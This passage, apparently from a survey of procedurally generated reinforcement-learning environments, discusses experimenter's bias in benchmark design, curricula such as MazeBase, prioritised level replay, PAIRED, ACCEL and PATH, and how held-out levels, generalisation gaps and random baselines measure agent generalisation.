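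A winnable world may also fail to test the skill its designers intended. In one Avalon task, the agent must open doors by lifting a latch. Some agents learned to grab the latch and jump, which opened the doors reliably. Albrecht and colleagues noted that agents could do this without understanding doors. TextWorld is less prone to this problem because a command does only what its rule lists, whereas simulated physics allows actions that no one planned.

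PlayTrain's automatic check is narrower. A script confirms that the game has the right interface and produces pictures, then plays the same random actions in two copies and requires identical results. All of the games passed on the first attempt, but a game with an unreachable exit would pass too. Truong and colleagues say that the model sometimes needs further instructions to match the intended design, and that people still have to play a new game to judge it. This is easy because the files run in a browser. Twenty people, told only the controls, played eight of the games for 100 seconds each. PPO or IMPALA eventually matched their average score in six of the games, though one took 81 million steps.

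The model is also limited in what it can write. The main PlayTrain games are two-dimensional and a few hundred lines long, and Truong and colleagues do not expect a prompt to produce a full copy of a modern console game.

### When researchers write both the rules and the test

Bellemare and colleagues wanted independent parties to make the tasks, to guard against experimenter's bias. A sandbox is open to this bias at every stage, since its developers usually write the rules, choose the settings and run the first experiments.

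Two of the later sandboxes had their difficulty set partly by how well one algorithm, PPO, performed on them. Staley and colleagues adjusted several Meta Arcade games while testing them with PPO, to get a reasonable spread of difficulty, and remarked that the testing could count as part of the design. PPO then learned 18 of the 24 games. Hjelm and colleagues likewise limited SEGAR's task settings according to PPO's performance. Neither group was promoting its own learning method, and a task on which every agent scores zero is useless for comparing agents. But the difficulty of both benchmarks is now centred on PPO, and Hjelm and colleagues expected that stronger algorithms could substantially change which tasks are solvable.

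MiniHack is the least open to the objection that researchers can invent a world to suit their method, because it takes its monsters, items and rules from NetHack, whose developers made them for human players. But Samvelyan and colleagues still designed the levels, decided which events would earn a reward and restricted the available actions. They also picked the character, which was a rogue for most navigation tasks, a caveman for tasks that involve using objects and a knight for some of the fights. In the labyrinth, they chose to start the Minotaur asleep and to include a wand that can kill it. Researchers who borrow a game's rules can still choose the parts of the game where their method works best.

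Having other people choose the tasks would help with this. MiniHack's website lists work by several outside groups, including a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech and the research institute AI2 for agents that learn one task after another. Samvelyan and colleagues also imported puzzles from earlier benchmarks, though AI researchers made those too.

Albrecht and colleagues object to NetHack for a different reason. They argue that mastering it takes too much specialised knowledge for it to suit research on generalisation. This is a serious problem for the full game, which people often take years to win even with a guide. The objection is weaker for MiniHack, where a level may contain nothing more unusual than a boulder and a river. Still, the more a level uses the rules that make NetHack special, the more likely an agent is to fail because it doesn't know what an item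 such as a towel does. Albrecht and colleagues built Avalon from scratch partly to avoid such problems, but this meant losing the protection of using rules written by someone else.

The objection also applies to games written by a language model. The researcher no longer writes the code, but still describes the game, plays the result and asks for changes until it is satisfactory. Truong and colleagues see researchers' ability to shape environments around their questions as an advantage. This helps with testing a specific hypothesis, but is the opposite of the independence Bellemare and colleagues asked for.

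Some of the remaining risk comes from small differences in how researchers run a test. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend comparing methods with the same actions, observations, character, reward and episode length, and reporting the median of at least five training runs. This prevents researchers from giving one method an easier version of a task, for example by letting only that method use TextWorld's list of valid commands. Researchers can still pick the tasks on which their method does well from the endless supply in a sandbox.

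## Adjustable difficulty and curricula

Researchers adjust a sandbox's settings to find where an agent starts to fail and to build curricula that begin with easy tasks. Curricula can help a great deal, but the numerical settings meant to control difficulty are less reliable than they seem.

### MazeBase's ten tasks

The games in *MazeBase* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) share components so that an agent could learn what a water tile does in one game and apply it in another. Each game takes place on a rectangular grid, where a square can hold a fixed block, a pushable block, water, a goal, a switch that the agent can set to one of several colours, or a door that the agent can pass only when the door's switch shows the matching colour. The agent reads a list of items and their positions relative to its own, such as a blue switch three squares to its right. "Info" items contain its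 instructions.

The program draws a new map for each game. Most maps are 5 to 10 squares on each side, with up to 20% blocks and up to 20% water. The ten tasks add settings of their own:

| Task | What the agent must do | Further settings |
|---|---|---|
| Multigoals | Visit the listed goals in order | 2–6 goals, 1–3 of them to visit |
| Exclusion | Visit every goal except the listed ones | 2–6 goals, 1–3 of them to visit |
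| Conditional Goals | Go to one goal if a switch has a certain colour, and otherwise to another | 2–6 goals, 2–6 colours |
| Switches | Turn all the switches to one colour | 1–5 switches, 1–6 colours |
| Light Key | Reach a goal that may be behind a door, using a switch to open it | Switches and colours |
| Goto | Reach a position given in fixed map coordinates | None |
| Goto Hidden | Look up a named goal's position in a list and go there | 1–6 goals |
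| Push Block | Push a block onto a switch | Smaller maps (3–7 squares), up to 10% blocks and water |
| Push Block Cardinal | Push a block to a named edge of the map | As for Push Block |
| Blocked Door | Reach a goal that may be behind a wall with a movable block in its gap | None |

Each action earns a reward of −0.1 and stepping on water a further −0.2, so every score is negative and the best are close to zero. Most games stop after 50 actions, so an agent that wanders over dry ground until then scores −5. Sukhbaatar and colleagues estimated that perfect play would average −0.89 over the ten tasks, equivalent to about nine actions on dry ground. They based this estimate on simple heuristics, and it is not exact. In Push Block Cardinal, one of their networks averaged −1.13, slightly better than the estimated optimum of −1.23.

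An estimate of perfect play is useful because a bigger map takes longer to cross however well the agent plays, so a falling score doesn't prove that the agent is struggling. In Multigoals, Sukhbaatar and colleagues increased the map size and the number of obstacles and goals, and compared two networks with the estimated optimum. As the game grew harder, an ordinary two-layer network fell behind the optimum much faster than a memory network, which stores items separately and searches them before acting.

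### A curriculum that follows the success rate

MazeBase's curriculum draws each game setting at random from a range, such as two to four goals. It raises the top of the range when the agent's success rate exceeds an upper threshold and lowers it when the rate falls below a lower threshold. The bottom of the range stays fixed, so the easiest games can still appear. For the last third of training, the curriculum uses the full range regardless of the agent's progress.

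Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are 50% and 80%, that only the number of goals varies, and that the range starts at two to three goals. The agent wins 95% of two-goal games and 75% of three-goal games, for an overall rate of 85%. This is above 80%, so the curriculum adds four-goal games. The agent wins only 10% of these, and its overall rate drops to 60%. This is between the thresholds, so the range stays the same until practice raises the three rates to, say, 98%, 90% and 70%. The average is now 86%, and the curriculum adds five-goal games. If the three rates had instead been 95%, 40% and 0%, the average would have been 45%, and the curriculum would have removed the four-goal games.

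An agent can stay inside the band while losing nearly all of the hardest games it plays, because the easy games count towards the average. The band is a rough guide to what the agent is ready for, and the right thresholds may depend on the task. *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a system that generates navigation tasks, sets eight difficulty levels by path length, starting direction and moving obstacles, and lowers its success threshold from 80% on the easiest level to 45% on the hardest.

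### The effect over ten runs

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each type of network on all ten tasks together for about ten million games, with and without the curriculum. They repeated this ten times with different random starting weights. The table gives the mean reward over the ten tasks, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Network | No curriculum | Curriculum | Best run, no curriculum | Best run, curriculum |
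|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −2.37 ± 0.01 | −2.28 ± 0.00 | −2.35 | −2.29 |
| Two-layer | −2.46 ± 1.20 | −1.77 ± 0.02 | −1.82 | −1.72 |
| Convolutional | −4.12 ± 0.85 | −2.17 ± 0.19 | −3.03 | −1.99 |
| Memory | −3.13 ± 1.14 | −1.78 ± 0.15 | −2.19 | −1.55 |

The curriculum mainly prevented bad runs for the two-layer network. Its best run without a curriculum was nearly as good as its typical run with one, but the curriculum reduced the spread across runs from 1.20 to 0.02. The curriculum also improved the memory network's best run. Both networks still incurred about twice the penalty of perfect play.

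The curriculum also reversed the ranking of the networks. The simple linear model had the best average of the four without the curriculum and the worst with it. A researcher who compared them without a curriculum would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which could learn these tasks.

The networks did not solve every task with more practice at easy versions. In Conditional Goals, even the best memory network scored −2.30 against an estimated optimum of −0.49. In that task and Exclusion, the networks seemed to visit every goal blindly instead of following the instructions. This strategy also works on small maps, so a curriculum that starts with them does little to discourage it.

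The networks without a curriculum trained on the full range of difficulty from the start, so the experiment can't show whether the moving limit mattered or whether any supply of easy games would have worked as well. Researchers tested this directly on walking robots in 2026.

### Treasure Hunter's thirty levels

Côté and colleagues designed Treasure Hunter, a TextWorld benchmark, with increasing levels of difficulty. The generator places the player and two objects on a map, and the welcome message names the object to find. Picking up that object earns +1, picking up the other earns −1, and either ends the game. A player who has picked up neither after 1,000 turns scores 0.

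Levels 1 to 10 have five rooms, no doors, and a quest that grows from one command to five. Levels 11 to 20 have ten rooms, closed doors and containers, and quests of two to ten commands. Levels 21 to 30 have twenty rooms, locks, and quests of three to twenty commands.

Côté and colleagues generated 100 games at each of nine levels and let every agent play each game once, so none could memorise a solution. They tested BYU and Golovin, two agents that other researchers had built for text games, and an agent that chose at random from the list of valid commands. The table shows the first and last level of each group.

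| Level | Rooms | Commands in quest | Random agent's score | Random agent's turns | BYU's score | Golovin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | −0.14 | 21 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 11 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 | 44 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.21 | 75 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 21 | 20 | 3 | 0.39 | 91 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.26 | 108 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

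The random agent scored −0.14 at level 10 and 0.39 at level 21, which is supposed to be much harder. If it always ended up with one of the objects, it took the right one in about 43 of 100 games at level 10 and about 70 of 100 at level 21. A score from 100 such games is uncertain by roughly 0.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

This may be partly because the quest gets shorter at the start of each group. At level 10, the right object is five commands away on a five-room map, so the wrong one is often closer. At level 21, the right object is three commands away on a twenty-room map, and the wrong one is probably further. Shorter quests don't explain the result at level 30, where the random agent still scored 0.26 on a quest of twenty commands.

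The random agent did need more turns at each successive level tested, from 10 at level 1 to 108 at level 30. Higher levels are therefore harder in that they take longer to finish, but the score mostly reflects which object the agent happens to reach first.

Scores for the other two agents are misleading in another way, because the rules punish an agent more for finding the wrong object than for finding nothing. Golovin scored −0.35 at level 5 and 0.04 at level 30, but the higher score does not reflect better play. At level 30 it usually ran out of time and scored 0, using an average of 919 turns compared with 136 at level 5.

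### Nominal and measured difficulty

Treasure Hunter shows that nominal difficulty, the order the builder intended, can differ from measured difficulty, which is how badly agents do. A builder can compare the two by testing agents at each difficulty level. *Agentick* (2026) tested four agents on 37 tasks, each with four difficulty levels. Mean success fell from 0.548 on easy to 0.334 on medium, 0.215 on hard and 0.173 on expert, and every agent did worse at each harder level. These figures are averages over all the tasks, so the levels could still be in the wrong order for some of them.

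The same table shows that difficulty affects agents unequally. A PPO agent scored higher than the language model GPT-5 mini on easy tasks (0.606 against 0.494) but lower on expert tasks (0.104 against 0.189), a reversal that testing at a single difficulty would have missed.

A weakness of measured difficulty is that it depends on which agent is tested. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) objects to estimating difficulty from one model's pass rate because the rate captures that model's particular weaknesses. Difficulty can also differ between robots. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots on terrain with slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks, scaled to each robot's size. After the same kind of training, a robot called W01-TEK crossed 84.5% of the test levels at one difficulty setting, while the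 other four crossed between 14.9% and 34.9%. Gilewicz and colleagues had chosen the terrain ranges to suit W01-TEK.

Some tasks allow a stronger guarantee. *RLVE* (2025), which generates problems for training language models, defines difficulty so that every harder problem contains an easier one. For example, anyone who can sort any list of eleven numbers can sort any list of ten, by adding a number smaller than the rest and then ignoring it. This establishes the order of the difficulty levels, but not how much harder each one is than the last. The method also doesn't fit most games, because a maze with more rooms need not contain the smaller maze, and extra doors can shorten a route or block it.

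### Choosing levels without difficulty labels

If difficulty labels are unreliable, a curriculum can try to do without them. The method in *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) receives only an identifying number for each level, so it can be used on Procgen, where researchers can't control what a level contains.

The method relies on the agent's own predictions. A PPO agent learns to estimate the return that it will get from each state. After an episode on a level, the training program compares these estimates with better ones based on the rewards that followed, and gives the level a score:

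S = (1/T) Σ |V̂ₜ − Vₜ|

Here T is the number of steps, Vₜ is the return that the agent predicted at step t, and V̂ₜ is the revised estimate. The score is low on levels that the agent always wins and on levels that are far too hard, because in both cases the agent predicts its return accurately. The score is high on levels that the agent wins only sometimes, and Jiang and colleagues argue that the agent can learn the most from these.

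Scores go out of date as the agent improves, so the program also favours levels that it has not used for a long time. It chooses level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ)P_S(i) + ρP_C(i)

P_S depends on the level's rank by score, and P_C is proportional to the time since the level was last used. For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set ρ, the weight on P_C, to 0.1 and made P_S proportional to (1/rank)¹⁰, which concentrates P_S almost entirely on the top-ranked level. Suppose there are three levels, ranked first, second and third, which the agent last played 1, 4 and 15 episodes ago. Their probabilities are about 90%, 2% and 7.5%. The third level has the lowest score but is more likely to be chosen than the second because the agent played it less recently.

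Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on unseen ones. Returns on the test levels were on average 28% higher than with uniform sampling, in which every training level is equally likely. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Much of the average gain came from *BigFish*, where the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, and the average across the other 15 games was about 17%.

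Jiang and colleagues checked which levels the method chose in MiniGrid, where levels have known difficulties. It moved from easier to harder levels during training, although it had no access to the difficulty labels. On the hardest set of mazes, this order emerged only after about 4,000 updates. They plotted a single randomly selected run for each environment, so the pattern may be less regular in general.

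### Generating levels to match the agent

Prioritised level replay chooses among existing levels, while unsupervised environment design also covers methods that create new ones. The name comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), in which a teacher program proposes levels and a student agent learns from them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that uniform random sampling is the special case in which the teacher does not favour any level.

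The difficulty is to choose a good objective for the teacher. A teacher rewarded whenever the student fails could simply produce impossible levels. The 2020 paper instead rewards it for regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return that the student gets:

regret(π, c) = max over π′ of J(π′, c) − J(π, c)

Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a maze and the student's average return. It is zero for an impossible maze, where no agent can score, and for an easy maze that the student always solves. If the best return is 0.9 and the student averages 0.2, the regret is 0.7, so the teacher has an incentive to propose that maze.

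Calculating exact regret requires the best policy for every level, which is not available. The 2020 method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the student and uses the difference between their returns to estimate regret. This requires about twice as much simulation. Other methods replace regret with a score based on prediction errors, such as the one used by Jiang and colleagues. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces ACCEL, which starts with simple levels, makes small random changes to those with high scores, and keeps the changed levels that also score highly.

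A simpler score, learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on the level. It is zero for levels the student always wins or always loses, and peaks at 0.25 when the student wins half the time. *GenEnv* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models by rewarding a task generator most when the model succeeds on 50% of a batch. These methods closely resemble MazeBase's success band, but they look for particular levels at the edge of the agent's ability instead of adjusting one difficulty limit for all levels.

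Regret also helps when a generator has many settings and their combined effect on difficulty is unknown. *Frontier Learning* (2026) drops the assumption that raising a setting makes a problem harder, and searches for combinations of settings with high regret.

### Refining a curriculum in 2026

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, instead relied on an order of difficulty that the researcher supplies. Their method, PATH, treats levels as points on a graph, with arrows from each level to slightly harder ones. In MiniGrid, a path starts with an empty room and adds one to five blocks at each step, up to a total of 60. The agent follows many paths at once. It moves to the next level when its average return on the current one reaches a threshold, and abandons the path after about 25 attempts without success. Once enough paths have ended, a second stage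 starts several new paths from each level with high prediction errors.

The researchers compared PATH with uniform sampling, prioritised level replay (PLR) and ACCEL on MiniGrid, Procgen's *Leaper* and BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged figure crosses rough ground. All the test levels were new to the agents.

| Test | Uniform | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: ten hand-made mazes, solved | 66% | 79% | 84% | 98% |
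| MiniGrid: 1,000 random mazes, solved | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| BipedalWalker: six types of terrain, mean return | 67 | 103 | 152 | 246 |
| BipedalWalker: 1,000 random terrains, solved | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| *Leaper*: 100 unseen levels, solved | 57% | 45% | 51% | 66% |

The hand-made mazes separate the methods far better than the random ones, since even uniform sampling solves 95% of the random mazes. Most of the random BipedalWalker terrains are too hard for any of the agents. When Liu and Chen reduced the maximum obstacle size, PATH solved 54.5% of the terrains and ACCEL solved 27.7%.

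In the main MiniGrid experiment, PATH never reached its second stage, the refinement that gives the paper its title. Its 98% came entirely from the first stage, which moves along random paths from easy to hard. In a shorter experiment that used both stages, PATH solved 76% of the hand-made mazes, against 70% for the first stage alone, a difference well within the spread between runs. The second stage helped more on BipedalWalker.

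In *Leaper*, Liu and Chen found that prioritised level replay did worse than uniform sampling, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found that it raised the average return from 4.2 to 6.8 (from 42% to 68% of games won). Liu and Chen suggest that uniform sampling did well because 300 training levels are few enough to cover evenly, but Jiang and colleagues used only 200 and still found replay better. Training was about a third as long in Liu and Chen's 2026 experiment, and the standard errors were 13 points for uniform sampling and 8 for replay, so chance may explain much of the difference. PATH's lead over uniform sampling in this game is uncertain for the same reason.

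Liu and Chen also tested PATH with errors in the order of difficulty. They replaced some of the steps to a harder level with jumps to a random level, and trained for half as long as before. On the hand-made mazes, PATH's success rate fell from 76% to 67% with 10% random jumps, 53% with 30% and 43% with 50%. ACCEL solved 56% and uniform sampling 18%. A flawed order was still much better than none, but with 30% or more random jumps PATH did worse than ACCEL, which relies less on the order.

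### Is it the curriculum or the easy levels?

Gilewicz and colleagues ran the control that the MazeBase experiment lacked. They compared 14 ways of choosing training levels on their five robots. On a given robot, every method used the same PPO learner and number of steps, and was run five times. Three of the 14 had no curriculum. One drew its terrain from the full range, one trained only on terrain scaled to a tenth of full difficulty, and one drew a random difficulty for every level.

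One of the curricula, which robotics researchers commonly use, closely resembles MazeBase's. Each group of 32 simulated robots moves up a step in difficulty when at least half succeed, and down when they travel too short a distance. The table gives the percentage of levels that two of the robots crossed. The random levels were at a quarter of full difficulty, and no method had trained on the new terrain types, such as regular staircases.

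| Training levels | Go1, random levels | Go1, new terrain | Barkour, random levels | Barkour, new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range, no curriculum | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy levels only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Random difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Difficulty follows success | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |

On random levels, training only on easy terrain did as well as the curriculum, so comparing the curriculum only with training on the full range would have overstated its benefit. On new terrain, the curriculum was clearly better, by 7.2 points for Go1 and 14.5 for Barkour. Easy training seems to have been enough for moderate versions of familiar terrain, while the curriculum also prepared the robots for terrain of a different shape. The test may favour easy training somewhat, since a quarter of full difficulty is closer to the easy levels than to most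 of the full range.

The success-based curriculum was among the statistically best methods more often than any other, in 13 of 20 comparisons across robots and test sets. ACCEL was among them in 11, and prioritised level replay in none. On the Spot robot, however, all 14 methods crossed between 14.1% and 17.9% of the random levels. These results come from one learning algorithm and one training budget per robot, and some robots were still improving when training ended.

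Curricula that adapt to the agent also make methods harder to compare. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the levels an agent trains on depend on its own learning history, so the training problem keeps changing. Two agents can start with the same generator and train on very different levels, so their training scores cannot be compared. Both agents therefore have to be tested on the same levels. The choice of test also matters, because on three of the five robots the method that did best on random levels did not do best on new terrain.

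## Held-out levels and the generalisation gap

Researchers test every agent on the same held-out levels, which no agent has trained on. An agent's generalisation gap is its average return on its training levels minus its average return on the held-out ones. A large gap suggests memorisation, but a small one is harder to interpret, because an agent that has learned nothing also has a small gap.

### Drawing the test at random

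In 2011, a typical experiment measured how much reward a learning method earned on one task. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, objected that researchers usually had the task's simulator and could keep adjusting the method until it suited that task. In the extreme case, a program that played the known best policy for Mountain Car would beat every program that had to learn it. They called this environment overfitting and thought it was mostly unintentional. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits them with recognising early that reinforcement learning methods can overfit.

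Their remedy was to draw each test task at random from a set of tasks Θ, according to a probability distribution μ. In a helicopter-hovering task from a competition, for example, the wind varied between trials and the agent had to adjust in flight. Researchers could practise with any number of winds but could not know which would come up in the test. Choosing μ also makes explicit how general a method should be.

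This stops a researcher from fitting a method to one wind, but not from fitting it to the whole distribution of winds, which may differ from the real weather. Whiteson and colleagues therefore proposed a secret version, in which a neutral party keeps the distribution hidden and researchers see only a few sample tasks. They expected this to work for one-off competitions, but probably not for comparing methods over several years, because the distribution would have to stay secret the whole time.

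They let agents keep learning during the test because they wanted to judge learning methods. They thought a policy would rarely overfit its training data in reinforcement learning, since an agent with a simulator can always collect more. But more data helps only if it contains new situations. An agent that plays the same 100 levels millions of times has plenty of data and can still memorise the levels.

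### The gap as a formula

For a policy π, the generalisation gap is

gap(π) = (1/n) Σ J(π, cᵢ) − (1/m) Σ J(π, c′ⱼ)

Here c₁ … cₙ are the training levels, c′₁ … c′ₘ are the held-out levels, and J(π, c) is the policy's expected return on level c, as in the contextual decision process. An agent that completes 99% of its training levels and 67% of the held-out ones has a gap of 32 percentage points.

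Suppose method A scores 90 on training levels and 70 on held-out levels, while method B scores 68 and 65. Method A does better on new levels, although its 20-point gap makes its training score a poor guide to performance there. Kirk and colleagues recommend comparing methods mainly by held-out return. They would use the gap to choose between nearly tied methods, or when a user most needs to know that performance will not drop far below its training level.

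Training return alone is a poor guide to generalisation. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that selecting algorithms and network designs by their training performance led to the wrong choice for new conditions.

### How many levels *CoinRun* takes

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the game *CoinRun* to measure overfitting precisely. The agent runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, past obstacles that kill it on contact. Only the coin earns a reward, so the average return measures the share of levels the agent completes. A seed determines everything about a level, and there are about four billion possible seeds.

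They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, where almost every episode used a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They compared the small network from the original DQN with the larger one from IMPALA, and repeated everything five times with new training sets. The table shows the percentage of levels completed, with gaps calculated before rounding.

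| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, held-out | Gap | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
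| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks completed nearly all of those levels and failed a third of the new ones. The IMPALA network needed about 4,000 training levels to nearly close this gap, and the small network about 16,000. The small network had its highest training score and its lowest held-out score with 100 training levels. With 500, the networks' scores differed by about one point on training levels and ten points on new levels.

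Other games need more levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only the area around it, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training levels and did not close until about 128,000. In a harder version of *CoinRun* with several coins per level, the gap had closed by 25,600 levels, when agents scored 12.2 on both training and held-out levels. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 on both, so agents could still improve with more levels after the gap had closed.

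Cobbe and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce overfitting when training on 500 levels. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more than penalising large weights or using dropout. Other researchers had found that similar randomness often failed to stop agents memorising mazes, so the benefit probably depends on the game.

### Procgen and its sixteen generators

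*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of games that began with *CoinRun* and was built to combine Atari's variety with a proper test on new levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues noted that Sonic's split into 47 training and 11 test levels gave agents too few levels to learn from and made progress hard to measure. In almost every Procgen game, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the generalisation gap. Training on that many levels takes a lot of compute, so the standard protocol uses 500 levels in hard mode or 200 in easy mode.

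Another experiment imitated the way agents train on Atari. Every episode began at the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level only after completing the current one. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general about the game. This is strong evidence that a rising score on a fixed sequence of levels can come from memorisation, though the experiment used Procgen games, not Atari.

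Procgen consists of 16 separate game generators, and agents are trained separately on each, so it tests generalisation to new levels, not new games. A high average over the 16 games shows that a learning method can produce policies that handle new levels in many different games, but not that any of those policies could play one of the other games. Cobbe and colleagues themselves remarked that generalising to new tasks is more plausible in benchmarks whose tasks share one environment or one set of physical rules.

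### What a seed hides

Kirk and colleagues describe generation from a seed as a black box. The researcher can choose only how many levels the agent trains on, so testing on held-out levels measures generalisation as a whole and cannot isolate any one kind. For example, an agent may do well on its training levels of *Miner*, in which the player digs through dirt for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders, and badly on the held-out ones. The held-out levels may have unfamiliar backgrounds or awkwardly placed boulders. The generator changes both at once, so the researcher cannot tell from the seed which one caused the poor performance.

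They contrast this with controllable factors, which are settings that the researcher chooses directly. In their example, a simulator has adjustable friction and gravity. During training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The researcher can then choose test settings that ask different things of the agent:

| Friction in the test | Gravity in the test | What the test measures |
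|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | Interpolation, with both values inside the training range |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A new combination of values that the agent has met only separately |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

A score averaged over random seeds can mix all of these. The results on Atari modes, where rule changes interacted, suggest that new combinations should be tested separately. Kirk and colleagues expect the easiest test to be interpolation between ordered values, such as amounts of friction, and the hardest to be extrapolation to a new value of an unordered factor, such as a type of object the agent has never seen. They see no reason to expect standard methods to respond correctly to entirely new values.

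Benchmark designers have mostly varied what is easy to change, since rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable rules. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and only 19 the rules.

Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, as in MiniHack, where the researcher sets the factors of interest and a generator fills in the rest. This adds another possible source of experimenter's bias, because the researcher can choose factors that a favoured method handles well.

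*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to heating and cooling. It generated 6,000 simulated buildings and tests separately for changes in the goal, the building's physics and the available controls. For example, an agent may train with control of only the air flow and then have to control the air temperature as well. Another test changes the type of building, which also changes the observations and actions.

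### Changing one visual factor at a time

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built *KAGE-Bench*, a platform game whose visuals can change while the physics and rewards stay the same. They made 34 pairs of training and test settings, with a single visual factor differing within each pair. For each pair, they trained ten PPO agents for 25 million steps. An agent succeeds if it gets nearly to the end of the course.

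| What changed | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Colour of the level's layout | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Distracting characters and shapes | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% |
| Appearance of the agent's character | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% |

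The averages hide large differences within each group. Agents that trained on a black background had no reason to learn to ignore colour, and they almost always failed when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Agents that trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% of their success on the same three new colours. Agents that trained on three background photographs lost none on a fourth.

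The choice of score also matters. With image filters, agents' success rate collapsed, although the distance they travelled fell by only 12%. They still ran in the right direction but no longer finished. A score based on distance would not have reflected most of the failure.

The results somewhat overstate the agents' performance. Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the best score each run reached at any point in training, including on the test setting, whereas someone using an agent would have to pick a version without seeing its test scores. They also chose the 34 pairs to include both mild and severe failures, based on a trial with the same type of agent, so the averages do not show how common such failures are.

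They also measured a policy that ignores the screen and always runs right and jumps. It succeeded 59% of the time, though its return was far lower than the trained agents' because each jump reduces the reward. The trained agents succeeded less often on average than this policy after a change of filter, lighting, layout colour or background. Without this baseline, their 42% success rate on new backgrounds might look like partial generalisation.

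### A random player for comparison

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) argued that every gap needs a reference point and proposed measuring the random floor, the score of random play, on both the training and held-out levels. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games in easy mode and tested them on 100 held-out levels. For each game, three agents used the IMPALA network and three used a variant that combines image features at several scales. Each agent trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual budget.

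A PPO agent assigns a probability to each of Procgen's 15 actions. The test program can sample an action from those probabilities, as in training, or always take the most probable one. Keshari tested the same agents both ways, on the same levels used for the random player.

| Game | Random floor, held-out | Sampled actions, held-out | Most probable actions, held-out | Gap with sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
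| *StarPilot* | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| *FruitBot* | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| *BigFish* | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| *CoinRun* | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| *Miner* | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| *Dodgeball* | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| *BossFight* | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| *Heist* | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

In *Miner*, the agents scored five times the floor with sampled actions and about half the floor with their most probable actions. All six agents followed this pattern. A researcher could therefore conclude that the agents had learned something useful on new levels or that they were worse than random, depending on how the agents chose actions. No fixed correction converts one result into the other, because the most probable actions did better than sampled actions in *FruitBot* and usually in *BossFight*.

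One possible reason is that an agent that always takes its most probable action can get stuck. If pushing against an immovable boulder is slightly more probable than any other action, the agent will push every time it sees the same picture, whereas an agent that samples its actions will eventually try something else. Another possible reason is that several buttons do the same thing. Suppose three buttons all move the player left, with a probability of 15% each, and another moves the player up, with a probability of 20%. An agent that always takes its most probable action will move up, although the total probability of moving left is 45%.

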